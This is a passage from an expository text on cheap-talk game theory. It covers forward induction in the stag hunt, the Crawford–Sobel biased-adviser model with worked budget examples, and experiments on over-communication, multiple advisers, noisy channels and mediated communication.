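A charge of only 10 points stopped most people from sending messages, yet they hunted stag almost as often. Blume and colleagues explain this by forward induction, which means interpreting a player's action by assuming she had a good reason for it. Suppose everyone stays silent and hunts rabbits, and one player unexpectedly pays 100 points to promise stag. She could have had 800 by staying silent, so she must be hoping for 900 and must intend to hunt stag. Her partner should then hunt stag too, and the rabbit equilibrium breaks down.

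Suppose both players pay for a message and then hunt stag. A player who stayed silent and hunted rabbits would get 800 points instead of 900, so her partner should conclude that she still plans to hunt stag and wants to save the fee. The only equilibrium without randomising that survives this reasoning is the one in which both stay silent and hunt stag. If a message costs 300, the argument fails, because even a successful promise would bring only 700 points, less than the 800 from hunting rabbits.

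Subjects behaved this way from the first round, so they did not need to learn it from experience. However, one of the three sessions without messages also converged on stag, so messages are not always necessary for coordinating on stag. Blume and colleagues doubt that the result extends beyond pairs. In a separate study with groups of nine, they found that charging for messages harmed coordination more seriously.

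Seeing the other hunter's preparations may be more reliable than hearing a promise. *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2026) analyses a stag hunt in which players must prepare before they act, get a noisy view of each other's preparations and can then revise their plans. Provided that players make small random mistakes, the probability that both hunt stag approaches one in every equilibrium as the view becomes more precise and getting it lowers their payoffs less, even when the rabbit equilibrium is risk-dominant.

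## The biased adviser: how much an interested expert can reveal

Unlike a hunter's promise, which is about what she will do, an expert's advice is usually about facts. Suppose an engineer knows what a project will cost, and a manager has to set its budget. The manager wants the budget to equal the cost, but the engineer wants it a little higher, and the manager knows by how much.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the standard model of such advice. In its simplest version, the cost $\theta$, in millions of dollars, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The engineer observes it and sends one message. The manager reads the message and chooses a budget $a$. Their losses are

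$$\text{manager: } (a-\theta)^2, \qquad \text{engineer: } (a-\theta-b)^2.$$

The manager's ideal budget is $\theta$ and the engineer's is $\theta+b$, where the bias $b$ is positive and known to both. A manager who is unsure of the cost does best to set the budget at the expected cost. In the example below $b=1/20$, so the engineer always wants $50,000 more than the project needs.

### Why an exact figure is not credible

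If the manager took the engineer's figures at face value, the engineer would report a cost of $400,000 as $450,000 and get the budget she wants. If he learned to subtract $50,000, she would report $500,000 instead. She can offset any fixed correction he makes, so there is no equilibrium in which he learns the exact cost.

The argument relies on her being able to exaggerate slightly. Wolitzky points out that a biased expert can still be honest when only a few states are possible. Suppose the project can cost only $0, $250,000, $500,000 or $750,000. The smallest exaggeration would then get the engineer $200,000 more than she wants, while the truth would get her $50,000 less. She therefore prefers to tell the truth, and would with any bias up to $125,000.

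When the cost can be any number, the budgets that the manager chooses in equilibrium must be some distance apart. Take two of them, $a<a'$. The engineer prefers whichever is closer to $\theta+b$, so she switches from one to the other at the cost $\theta^*$ for which $\theta^*+b=(a+a')/2$. All the costs that lead to $a$ are at or below $\theta^*$, and $a$ is their average, so $a\le\theta^*$. It follows that

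$$\frac{a'-a}{2}=\theta^*+b-a\ \ge\ b, \quad\text{so}\quad a'-a\ge 2b.$$

With a bias of $50,000, any two budgets differ by at least $100,000, so there can be only a few of them. Each budget corresponds to an interval of costs, and the manager learns from the engineer's message only which interval the cost is in. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria take this form for a much wider class of preferences and distributions. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found and repaired mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself was correct.

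### How vague the engineer has to be

Suppose the cut-offs $0=\theta_0<\theta_1<\dots<\theta_N=1$ divide the possible costs into $N$ intervals. The manager sets the budget at the midpoint of the interval he hears about. An engineer whose cost is exactly at a cut-off $\theta_i$ must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages, so her ideal budget must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

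$$\theta_i+b-\frac{\theta_{i-1}+\theta_i}{2}=\frac{\theta_i+\theta_{i+1}}{2}-\theta_i-b,$$

which simplifies to

$$\theta_{i+1}-\theta_i=(\theta_i-\theta_{i-1})+4b.$$

Each interval is therefore longer than the one below it by $4b$. If neighbouring intervals were equally long, an engineer at the cut-off would choose the higher message, because she wants a little more than the truth. Lengthening the upper interval raises its midpoint until the higher budget overshoots her ideal by as much as the lower one falls short.

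If the first interval has length $\ell$, the lengths are $\ell,\ \ell+4b,\ \ell+8b$ and so on, and they must add up to 1:

$$N\ell+2N(N-1)b=1.$$

The length $\ell$ of the first interval must be positive, so an equilibrium with $N$ intervals exists only if $2N(N-1)b<1$. For $b=1/20$, the left-hand side is 0.6 with three intervals and 1.2 with four, so three is the maximum. With three intervals, $\ell=2/15$ and the cut-offs are $2/15$ and $7/15$.

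| Cost of the project | Length of the interval | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Below $133,000 | 2/15 | $67,000 |
| $133,000 to $467,000 | 5/15 | $300,000 |
| Above $467,000 | 8/15 | $733,000 |

These messages are credible because the engineer can no longer tell a small lie. If the project costs $400,000, she wants $450,000. The truthful message gives her $150,000 too little, but the next one up would give her $283,000 too much.

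Within an interval of length $L$, the manager's expected loss is $L^2/12$, and the cost falls in that interval with probability $L$. His expected loss is therefore

$$\frac{1}{12}\left[\left(\tfrac{2}{15}\right)^3+\left(\tfrac{5}{15}\right)^3+\left(\tfrac{8}{15}\right)^3\right]\approx 0.0159,$$

compared with $1/12\approx0.0833$ if he learns nothing. Taking square roots to get a typical error, advice reduces it from about $289,000 to $126,000.

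The engineer's expected loss is the manager's plus $b^2$, or 0.0184. If she could commit to telling the truth, it would be 0.0025. Most of her loss comes from not being believed, and the rest from the manager's refusal to give her the extra $50,000.

### How quickly advice loses its value

The same formulas give the manager's expected loss for other biases. The last column shows what he would lose by letting the engineer set the budget herself.

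| Bias $b$ | Most intervals possible | Loss with the best one-message advice | Loss if the engineer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 1/5 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 3/10 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

Even two intervals are possible only if $b<1/4$. When $b$ is $1/4$ or more, a single message conveys nothing, although both people still want a larger budget for a more expensive project. Extra rounds of talk, a noisy channel or a mediator can sometimes do better than a single message.

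In every row but the last, the manager would do better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice. According to Wolitzky, the best rule for delegating lets the engineer choose any budget up to $1-b$, as long as $b$ is below 1/2. But the manager has to commit to the rule in advance, because once the engineer has chosen, he can work out the cost from her choice and would want to take back the extra $50,000. If she expected that, she would choose differently.

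### What the engineer actually says

The equations determine the intervals but not the words used to report them. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of experiments with the same title as the original paper, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) suggest that a statement like "the cost is between $467,000 and a million" would sound stilted. An engineer might instead say "a million" whenever the cost is in the top interval. Almost every such statement would be a lie, but the manager would understand which interval was meant and set the budget at $733,000.

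He can still be worse off for it. If the project costs $480,000, the engineer says "a million" and the budget is $253,000 too high. He would have preferred the middle message, which would have made the budget only $180,000 too low. Blume, Lai and Lim think it is hard to deny that such a sender lies to the receiver and deceives him, even though he knows her strategy.

### Which equilibrium to expect

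A bias of 1/20 also allows a two-interval equilibrium, divided at $400,000, and a babbling equilibrium. The manager's expected loss is 0.0233 with two intervals and 0.0833 with babbling. Before the engineer learns the cost, both people prefer the three-interval equilibrium, and applied work usually assumes that they play it.

In *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (2008), Chen, Kartik and Sobel do not find this reason compelling, because an engineer who already knows the cost may prefer babbling. If the project costs $450,000, babbling gives her exactly the $500,000 she wants, while the three-interval equilibrium gives her $300,000.

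They propose a condition called "no incentive to separate". It requires that the sender with the lowest type should not want to reveal it, if she somehow could. Here, that is an engineer whose project costs nothing, who wants $50,000 and would get nothing if the manager knew the truth. She compares that shortfall of $50,000 with what each equilibrium gives her:

- With three intervals she gets $67,000, which is only $17,000 from her ideal, so she prefers to stay in the group.
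- With two intervals she gets $200,000, which is $150,000 too much, so she would rather reveal the cost.
- With babbling she gets $500,000 and would want even more strongly to reveal it.

Only the three-interval equilibrium passes. In general, the engineer with the lowest cost gets $\ell/2$ and wants $b$, so the condition holds when $\ell\le4b$. Substituting the formula for the lengths turns $\ell>4b$ into $2N(N+1)b<1$, which is the condition for an equilibrium with one more interval. Therefore only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes the test. Chen and colleagues prove the same for other preferences and distributions under a regularity condition.

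Farrell's neologism test, by contrast, rejects every equilibrium here, even the one with three intervals. Suppose the engineer says, "The cost is above $756,000." If the manager believed her, he would raise the budget from $733,000 to $878,000. Engineers with costs above $756,000 would gain from being believed and all others would lose, so the statement is a credible neologism.

To justify their condition, Chen and colleagues add a small chance that the engineer always tells the truth and a small chance that the manager believes any figure. Babbling is then no longer an equilibrium. If all the strategic engineers named the same figure, it would have to be a million. Otherwise only an honest engineer would say "a million", the manager would believe her, and a strategic engineer whose project cost a million would want to say it too. But then only an honest engineer would say "zero". The manager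 would believe that as well, and a strategic engineer with a very cheap project would rather say "zero" than accept about $500,000.

A small penalty for lying leads to the same selection. Both arguments also assume that engineers with higher costs never name lower figures, and the second assumes that higher figures never lead to lower budgets. The selection depends on these assumptions. Without them, in a version with finitely many costs, messages and budgets, any equilibrium can be the limit of equilibria with a few honest people.

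Gordon and colleagues argue from ordered messages, without assuming that any players are honest or credulous. Under the same regularity condition, their argument also selects the outcome with the most intervals. It determines which messages are used as well. An engineer who wants more than the truth warrants uses only the highest messages available, so she exaggerates even in equilibrium.

The effect of evidence would depend on what it could prove. If the engineer could prove that the cost was no higher than some figure, this would rule out the equilibria that fail Chen and colleagues' condition, but not the three-interval equilibrium. If instead she could prove that the cost was at least some figure, the manager would learn the exact cost. An engineer with a million-dollar project would prove its cost, so the manager would infer a lower cost without such proof. The engineer with the next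 highest cost would then want to prove hers too, and so on down to zero.

### What people reveal in the laboratory

John Dickhaut, Kevin McCabe and Arijit Mukherji ran the first direct test of the theory in 1995. As Blume, Lai and Lim describe it, there were four possible states and four actions, and a sender could name any run of consecutive states. Four senders and four receivers played twelve rounds with random matching. When the bias was smaller, messages conveyed more information, actions matched the state better and receivers earned more, as predicted. The data fitted more than one equilibrium at low biases and none at higher biases.

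Cai and Wang (2006) used the states 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and let receivers choose any whole number from 1 to 9. The sender selected a set of states, and the receiver saw one number drawn at random from that set. Greater bias again reduced the information conveyed. But when the bias was so large that babbling was the only equilibrium, messages still carried information and receivers still responded to them. Researchers call this over-communication, meaning that senders reveal more, and receivers trust more, than in equilibrium.

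Later experiments also found over-communication. Joseph Wang, Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer found it in a game with five states and biases of 0, 1 and 2. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found it again in Taiwan, using the same game and a three-state version, so the result is not peculiar to one laboratory.

The extra information does not necessarily make anyone better off. Both sides would gain on average if receivers interpreted it correctly, but in Cai and Wang's experiment, average payoffs were close to those in equilibrium. Some receivers gained from honest senders, but others lost by trusting senders who exaggerated.

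Experience does not always remove it either. In a 2001 experiment by Andreas Blume and others, one type of sender wanted to be recognised, and a second type wanted to be mistaken for the first. No equilibrium allowed receivers to recognise the first type. Participants played 20 practice rounds of a game with common interests, then 35 rounds of this one. In the last five rounds, the first type always got its maximum payoff, provided that the messages had a meaning from the start. Senders of the second type often imitated the first, but some gave themselves away by asking for the action that suited them best. This happened often enough that receivers kept following the recommendations.

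### Dislike of lying, or too few steps of reasoning

One explanation is that people find lying unpleasant. Suppose a lie costs the engineer $k(m-\theta)^2$, where $m$ is the figure she reports, and that the cost of a project has no upper limit. Let the manager subtract a fixed amount $c$ from whatever she says. She then chooses $m$ to minimise

$$(m-c-\theta-b)^2+k(m-\theta)^2.$$

For him to be right, she must exaggerate by exactly $c$. Setting the derivative to zero at $m=\theta+c$ gives $c=b/k$. With $k=1$, she overstates every cost by $50,000, he subtracts $50,000, and he learns the truth. The exaggeration is a costly signal, since a larger lie would hurt her more than the extra budget would help her. As $k$ shrinks toward zero, the exaggeration grows without limit. When project costs have an upper limit, as in Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, engineers with expensive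 projects cannot keep naming higher figures, so they all make the highest possible claim.

The other explanation is limited depth of reasoning. The level-$k$ models of the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes started from players who act at random. Cai and Wang start instead from a level-0 sender who tells the truth and a level-0 receiver who believes her. Suppose the states are the whole numbers from 1 to 5, and the sender wants the action to be one higher than the state:

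- A level-1 sender expects to be believed and adds 1, so in the five states she says 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5.
- A level-1 receiver expects this and subtracts 1, at least from messages below 5.
- A level-2 sender expects the subtraction and adds 2, so she says 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5.

Each step makes the messages less informative, though they still depend on the truth. But with a large enough bias, a level-2 sender always names the highest number. In Cai and Wang's data, "9" was by far the most common message overall, and the most common in every state except the lowest. For 75% of subjects, the predictions of one type matched more than 60% of the subject's choices. Of the subjects classified this way, most senders were at level 1 or 2, and most receivers were at level 2 or responded optimally to how senders actually behaved.

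Limited reasoning can explain why receivers trust senders too much, which a dislike of lying alone cannot. If receivers understood that senders disliked lying, they would correct for the exaggeration, and payoffs would rise above the equilibrium level. But limited reasoning cannot explain all the honesty. In Cabrales and colleagues' experiment, most one-way senders told the truth even when a lie that took almost no thought would have earned them more. Limited reasoning also explains what people do after 40 rounds less convincingly, because level-$k$ models mainly describe first attempts at a game.

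Physical measurements do not settle the question. Wang, Spezio and Camerer tracked senders' eyes and found that they looked too much at the payoffs for the true state, which fits level-$k$ reasoning that begins with the truth. Senders' pupils also widened more when they told bigger lies, which could reflect guilt or mental effort.

People's choices when they can be vague are better evidence that they dislike lying. Marta Serra-Garcia, Eric van Damme and Jan Potters studied a game in which a leader knew whether the return on a joint project was low, intermediate or high. When it was intermediate, the leader did best if the follower thought it might be high. When only exact statements were available, leaders often lied and called an intermediate return high. When vague statements were also available, they used those instead. Followers could have inferred from the vagueness that the return was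 intermediate, but they generally did not.

Daniel Wood also found that messages like "the state is 1, 2 or 3" improved communication in a five-state game. When he estimated a model that included both explanations, each helped explain over-communication, but limited reasoning mattered more. That is plausible, because lying well in these games takes some calculation and the other player's reasoning is hard to predict.

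### More than one thing to report

An adviser who reports a single number can distort it only upwards or downwards. With two facts to report, even an extremely biased adviser may have something credible to say. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, a seller knows how much each of her two goods is worth to a buyer, who wants at most one. The seller cares only about making a sale, so the buyer ignores her when she says that both are excellent, but she has no reason to lie about which is better.

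If the value of each good and the value of the buyer's private alternative are equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, the better good is worth 2/3 on average. Telling the buyer which good is better then raises the probability of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain. Wolitzky doubts that this result is robust, because the seller is exactly indifferent between the goods, and a slight private preference for selling one of them might determine what she says.

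### Two advisers on one question

A manager who distrusts one engineer could ask a second. Suppose both know the cost, both want too large a budget, and they report at the same time. If he bases the budget on the lower figure, honest reporting is an equilibrium, because when one engineer tells the truth, the other cannot raise the budget by exaggerating and does not want to lower it.

*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 1999) shows that this equilibrium is fragile. Suppose each engineer has a tiny chance of observing a random cost instead of the true one. If their reports differ, the manager should conclude that one engineer is mistaken. With all costs equally likely, he has no reason to favour either report, so his best budget is approximately their average. An engineer who overstates the cost by $100,000 then raises the budget by $50,000, which is exactly what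 she wants. Battaglini proves that truthful reporting does not survive such mistakes when the advisers report on a single number. The two engineers could also agree beforehand to exaggerate by the same amount.

William Minozzi and Jonathan Woon ran an experiment in which two advisers, whose biases only they knew, reported on a single number. States and actions ranged from −100 to 100, and messages from −150 to 150. Receivers did well at first by averaging the two reports, but the advisers exaggerated more and more as the session went on, and communication broke down.

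### Believing each adviser on a different question

The problem disappears when the decision has two parts and the advisers have different biases. Suppose a minister must choose two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and wants them to match two facts, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, which both advisers know. Adviser 1 wants $a_1$ to be 2 higher than $\theta_1$ but has no bias about $a_2$. Adviser 2 wants $a_2$ to be 2 higher than $\theta_2$ but has no bias about $a_1$. Their losses are

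$$\text{adviser 1: } (a_1-\theta_1-2)^2+(a_2-\theta_2)^2, \qquad \text{adviser 2: } (a_1-\theta_1)^2+(a_2-\theta_2-2)^2.$$

The minister asks adviser 1 only about $\theta_2$ and adviser 2 only about $\theta_1$, and believes both. Suppose the true values are 3 and 5. If adviser 1 truthfully says "5", the minister chooses $a_1=3$ and $a_2=5$, and adviser 1 loses 4. If he says "6" instead, he loses 5. He would like to raise $a_1$, but the minister ignores anything he says about it. Adviser 2 is in the same position, so both tell the truth and the minister learns both values. The biases here are 2, but the result holds for biases of any size.

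The minister must know who sent each report. If the reports were anonymous, adviser 1 could send a false figure for $\theta_1$ and pass it off as adviser 2's. With authenticated messages, the minister can see that the figure came from adviser 1 and ignore it. He must also know the direction of each adviser's bias, but not its size.

This equilibrium survives occasional mistakes, because each adviser supplies a different number and the reports cannot contradict each other. Collusion also fails, to the minister's benefit, because the advisers face a prisoner's dilemma. If each added 1 to his report, both losses would fall from 4 to 2. But adviser 1's report affects only $a_2$, which he wants to be accurate, so he does best to tell the truth whatever adviser 2 does. If only adviser 2 added 1, adviser 1 would lose 1 and adviser 2 would lose 5.

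Battaglini proves that full revelation is possible with quadratic losses unless the biases point in the same or exactly opposite directions, so each adviser's bias need not be confined to one number. Suppose adviser 1 still wants only $a_1$ to be higher, but adviser 2 wants both numbers to be higher by the same amount. The minister then asks adviser 2 for $\theta_1$ and adviser 1 for the sum $\theta_1+\theta_2$. If adviser 2 overstates $\theta_1$, the minister raises $a_1$ but lowers $a_2$ by the same amount, so adviser 2 gains nothing. Adviser 1's report again affects only $a_2$. In the published version, *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002), Battaglini concludes that full revelation depends on how the advisers' preferences behave near the decision maker's ideal point, not on how far apart the advisers' ideal points are.

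The construction assumes that any combination of reports could be true. Wolitzky describes a result by Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi for cases where this assumption fails, such as when the possible facts form a disc. Some pairs of reports are then impossible, and an adviser can gain by changing his report on one question so that a more favourable answer to the other becomes possible. No fully revealing equilibrium survives small mistakes in such cases.

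Experiments by Ernest Lai, Wooyoung Lim and Joseph Wang support the basic idea but also show its limits. Subjects played 50 rounds in which the state was a pair of answers to two questions, each with two possible answers. Receivers identified the state more often with two senders than with one. Senders followed the fully revealing equilibrium much more closely when they could speak only about the question on which they agreed with the receiver. They followed it less closely when the experimenters ruled out one of the four possible pairs of answers.

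Vespa and Wilson (2016) represented the two questions as points on two circles, with 360 positions on each. The equilibrium predicted behaviour reasonably well when each sender agreed with the receiver on one of the two circles. When full revelation required the receiver to combine the reports, as the minister does with the sum, it disappeared, and senders exaggerated in the direction of their own interests.

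## The same adviser with more rounds, noise or a mediator

A manager with only one engineer to ask can still change how he and the engineer communicate, though he can't check one report against another. Suppose the engineer always wants \$100,000 more than the project costs, so that $b=1/10$. From a single credible message, the manager then learns only whether the cost is above or below \$300,000, and his expected loss is 0.0308.

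### A conversation that may be cut short

*The art of conversation* (Krishna and Morgan, 2004) has the two meet before the engineer makes her final report. The formulas in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) give the following conversation for this bias. The engineer first says whether the cost is above or below \$200,000. At the same moment, the two hold a jointly controlled lottery. For example, each names a number from 0 to 8, and they take the remainder when the sum is divided by 9. Four of the nine remainders mean "stop", and the other five mean "go on".

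| First statement | Lottery | Second statement | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below \$200,000 | – | – | \$100,000 |
| Above \$200,000 | Stop (4/9) | – | \$600,000 |
| Above \$200,000 | Go on (5/9) | Below \$400,000 | \$300,000 |
| Above \$200,000 | Go on (5/9) | Above \$400,000 | \$700,000 |

An engineer whose project costs \$200,000 wants \$300,000. If she says "below", she gets \$200,000 too little, a loss of $0.2^2=0.04$. If she says "above", she gets exactly what she wants with probability 5/9 and \$300,000 too much with probability 4/9, an expected loss of $\tfrac49\cdot0.3^2=0.04$. She is therefore indifferent, and engineers with lower costs prefer to say "below".

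If the talk always went on, an engineer with a cost of \$180,000 would say "above" and then "below \$400,000" to get \$300,000. She is deterred by the risk that the talk stops after "above" and leaves her with a \$600,000 budget. When the talk goes on, the manager learns which of three intervals the cost is in, and his expected loss is 0.0193. When it stops, his loss is 0.0433. The average is 0.0300, slightly better than the 0.0308 he would get with a single message. The engineer gains as much as he does, because her expected loss is always his plus $b^2$.

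Neither the manager nor the engineer could be trusted to decide alone whether to stop. The manager would always want to hear more. An engineer with a cost of \$250,000 would want to continue, while one with a cost of \$400,000 would rather accept \$600,000 than get \$300,000 or \$700,000.

The engineer can still speak after the lottery has come up "stop", but the manager ignores what she says and she has no reason to make it informative, so the rest of the conversation is a babbling equilibrium. This is a weak point in the construction because the manager would rather listen, and if both expected him to, the threat that kept her first statement honest would disappear. The honest equilibrium in the York experiment had the same renegotiation problem.

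Krishna and Morgan have a different construction in which a conversation can be informative at larger biases, up to $1/\sqrt8\approx0.354$. A single message conveys nothing once the bias reaches 1/4.

### Conversations without a deadline

Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, characterise the equilibrium payoffs in all two-player games where one side is better informed and the two can talk for as long as they like. Their theory assumes finitely many types, so it does not cover the engineer example, where the project can have any cost between 0 and 1. A job interview can illustrate the theory.

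Suppose Sally has a talent for accounts, sales or design, each with probability 1/3, and only she knows which. Rayco can give her a post in any of the three departments or a trainee post split between sales and design. Each payoff pair lists Sally's payoff first.

| Sally's talent | Accounts | Sales | Design | Trainee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 2, 10 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Sales | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 1, 6 |
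| Design | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 1, 6 |

Sally cannot credibly reveal her exact talent in one message, because if her talent were for accounts, she would claim it was for sales and get 3 instead of 2. She can credibly say whether her talent is for accounts. If she says it isn't, Rayco makes her a trainee, which gives Rayco 6, more than the 5 it would expect from guessing between sales and design. Rayco's expected payoff is then $22/3\approx7.3$, the most it can get in any equilibrium with a single message.

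Suppose that whenever Sally says "not accounts", she and Rayco hold a fair lottery. If it comes up "go on", she names her talent and gets the matching post. Otherwise she becomes a trainee. If her talent is for accounts, lying would get her either 3 or 0, an average of 1.5, so she prefers to admit it and get 2. With either of the other talents she now expects 1.5 instead of 1, and Rayco's expected payoff rises to $26/3\approx8.7$.

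This conversation has both kinds of stage that Aumann and Hart describe. Let $p$ be the listener's beliefs, $a$ the list of the speaker's expected payoffs, one for each type, and $\beta$ the listener's expected payoff.

- In a revealing stage, the informed player says something that changes $p$ and $\beta$. The list $a$ stays the same, because a type that might send either of two messages must expect the same from both.
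- In a compromise stage, the players hold a lottery over ways to continue. The beliefs $p$ stay the same, while $a$ and $\beta$ move to the payoffs of whichever continuation the lottery selects.

In both kinds of stage, the average of the possible next values equals the current value. If the conversation has already ruled out a type, that type's entry in $a$ is only an upper limit on what it could have gained by pretending to be another type. Aumann and Hart show that a combination of payoffs can arise in an equilibrium of the game with talk exactly when some sequence of these stages leads from it to equilibria of the underlying game, given what the listener believes by then. They call such a sequence a dimartingale.

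The sequence may be infinite. If everyone knows which stage is last, that stage must be credible with nothing after it, which limits what the stage before it can achieve. Some outcomes are therefore possible only without a fixed deadline. *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) reports that Françoise Forges had already found a difference between long talk and a single message in a model resembling a job interview. The paper adds that Aumann and Hart's characterisation is too abstract to yield a procedure for checking whether a mediator would improve on talk in a given game.

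A related result suggests how many rounds might matter. *Bayesian Conversations* (Paes Leme, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) studies conversations in which both sides have private information and commit in advance to a protocol, so the talk is not cheap. When each side has two types and only one player acts, choosing between two actions, the best outcome either takes at most six rounds or can only be approached over infinitely many.

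### A channel that sometimes fails

Roger Myerson described a game in 1991 in which an unreliable messenger helps both sides. States A and B are equally likely. A sender knows which is the true state, and a receiver chooses X, Y or Z. Each payoff pair lists the sender's payoff first.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| State B | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

With reliable messages, the receiver always chooses Y. If the sender announced state A whenever it was true, silence would reveal state B and the receiver would respond with Z. The sender would then get 0 in state B, but could get 1 by announcing A instead.

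Suppose instead that the only messenger is a carrier pigeon that gets lost half the time. The sender releases it only in state A. If it arrives, the receiver chooses X. If it doesn't, the receiver can no longer be certain that the state is B, because the pigeon may have been lost. State B is only twice as likely as state A, and Y is still a best response. In state B the sender now gets 2 by staying silent and would get 1.5 on average by releasing the pigeon. The sender's expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.5 and the receiver's from 2 to 2.25.

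*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) applies the idea to the biased adviser. With some known probability, the channel replaces the engineer's message with a random one, and the manager can't tell when this has happened. He therefore moves his budgets towards the average cost of \$500,000. This raises the budgets for cheap projects, which brings them closer to what the engineer wants and gives her less reason to exaggerate. It lowers the budgets for expensive projects, which has the opposite effect, but the engineer can still reveal more overall.

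For the engineer with $b=1/10$, the best error rate is 1/126. Blume and colleagues note that losing messages works as well as replacing them, and that version is easier to follow. The engineer sends nothing if the cost is below \$40,000, one letter if it is between \$40,000 and \$320,000, and a different letter if it is higher, and one letter in 126 goes missing.

A manager who receives no letter must allow for the chance that it was lost. Silence is deliberate in 4% of all cases and accidental in about 0.8%, when the cost is \$520,000 on average. His best budget is therefore

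$$\frac{0.04\times0.02+\tfrac{0.96}{126}\times0.52}{0.04+\tfrac{0.96}{126}}=0.1,$$

or \$100,000. The letters lead to budgets of \$180,000 and \$660,000. An engineer whose project costs \$40,000 wants \$140,000, exactly halfway between the budgets for silence and the first letter. If no letters went missing, silence would get her only \$20,000, and she would send the letter.

The manager's expected loss is again 0.0300. With the same three intervals and no errors it would be 0.0280, but without errors the engineer would not keep to those intervals. The lost letters raise the loss to 0.0285, and not knowing which silences are accidental raises it further, to 0.0300. This is still below the 0.0308 the manager can get through a perfect channel.

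Blume and colleagues prove that a small enough amount of noise helps for almost every bias below 1/2, and that any amount helps for biases between 1/4 and 1/2. The exceptions are biases of 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on, where a single message without noise already achieves the best possible result. Krishna and Morgan's lottery works because large errors hurt the engineer more than proportionately, so she will give up information to avoid a risk. Noise can help even if losses are proportional to the error.

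Message integrity is therefore not always in the players' interest. Noise helps only if their interests conflict. If the engineer had no bias, she could reveal the exact cost through a perfect channel, and noise would only destroy information. The errors must also be random and occur at a known rate, which would not be the case if an outsider altered messages for a purpose. The players may not need to control the error rate, though. If different messages fail at different rates, and some of those rates are close enough to the ideal, the players can do almost as well by choosing which messages to use.

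### The best a mediator can do

A mediator can reproduce any noisy channel or lottery, so none of these can do better than the best mediated outcome. Goltsman and colleagues found that outcome for the engineer and the manager. The engineer reports the cost privately to the mediator, who recommends a budget that the manager is free to reject.

Let $L$ be the manager's expected loss, $y(\theta)$ the average budget for a project of cost $\theta$, and $\ell(\theta)$ the engineer's expected loss. The manager obeys only if every recommended budget equals the expected cost given that recommendation. The average budget must then be 1/2, and

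$$L=\frac13-\int_0^1\theta\,y(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The engineer is honest only if her loss changes with the cost at the rate $\ell'(\theta)=2(\theta+b-y(\theta))$. Her average loss is $L+b^2$, so

$$L+b^2=\ell(0)+\int_0^1 2(1-\theta)(\theta+b-y(\theta))\,d\theta=\ell(0)+b-2L,$$

and therefore

$$L=\frac{b(1-b)+\ell(0)}{3}.$$

The manager's loss thus depends only on the bias and on $\ell(0)$, the loss of an engineer whose project costs nothing. Since $\ell(0)$ cannot be negative, no mediator can reduce the manager's loss below $b(1-b)/3$. For any bias below 1/2, a mediator reaches this bound by ensuring that an engineer with a zero-cost project gets exactly the budget $b$ she wants. If the bias is above 1/2, even a mediator cannot make advice informative.

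For example, suppose $b=1/3$, so the engineer wants \$333,000 too much. One optimal mediator recommends \$333,000 if she reports a cost below \$111,000. If she reports a higher cost, it recommends \$333,000 with probability 5/32 and \$556,000 otherwise. The manager's expected loss is $2/27\approx0.0741$, compared with $1/12\approx0.0833$ for a single message, which conveys nothing at this bias.

The manager follows the mediator's recommendation of \$333,000 because he does not know which report from the engineer led to it. In 4/9 of such cases the project costs \$56,000 on average, and in the other 5/9 it costs \$556,000 on average, so \$333,000 is correct on average. The mediator has to keep the engineer's report secret because the manager would change the budget if he could see it.

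| Bias $b$ | Loss with one message | Loss with the best mediator | Can a finite conversation match the mediator? | Loss under the best binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | Yes | 0.0023 |
| 1/10 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | Yes | 0.0087 |
| 1/5 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | No | 0.0293 |
| 1/4 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | No | 0.0417 |
| 1/3 | 0.0833 | 0.0741 | No | 0.0617 |

A finite conversation reaches the bound if $b$ is at most 1/8, where Krishna and Morgan's construction is optimal, but not if $b$ is between 1/8 and 1/2. Suppose $b=1/5$. Reaching the bound would require giving exactly \$200,000 to an engineer whose project costs nothing. Goltsman and colleagues show that in a conversation this budget must then go to all projects costing less than \$400,000 and to no others. But an engineer with a cost just under \$400,000 wants almost \$600,000. By claiming a higher cost, she could guarantee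 herself a budget between \$400,000 and \$700,000, which she would much prefer to \$200,000.

A mediator prevents this by sometimes recommending the low budget for an expensive project too, so a high report no longer guarantees a high budget. Goltsman and colleagues suspected, but could not prove, that conversations of unlimited length also fall short of the bound for these biases.

The last column shows what the manager could achieve by binding himself in advance, for instance to an arbitrator's recommendations. Goltsman and colleagues prove that the best binding rule is the simple one from the previous section, which lets the engineer choose any budget up to $1-b$. The best mediator closes half of the gap between a single message and this rule when the bias is 1/4, but only about 4% when it is 1/10.

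### When a mediator is worth having

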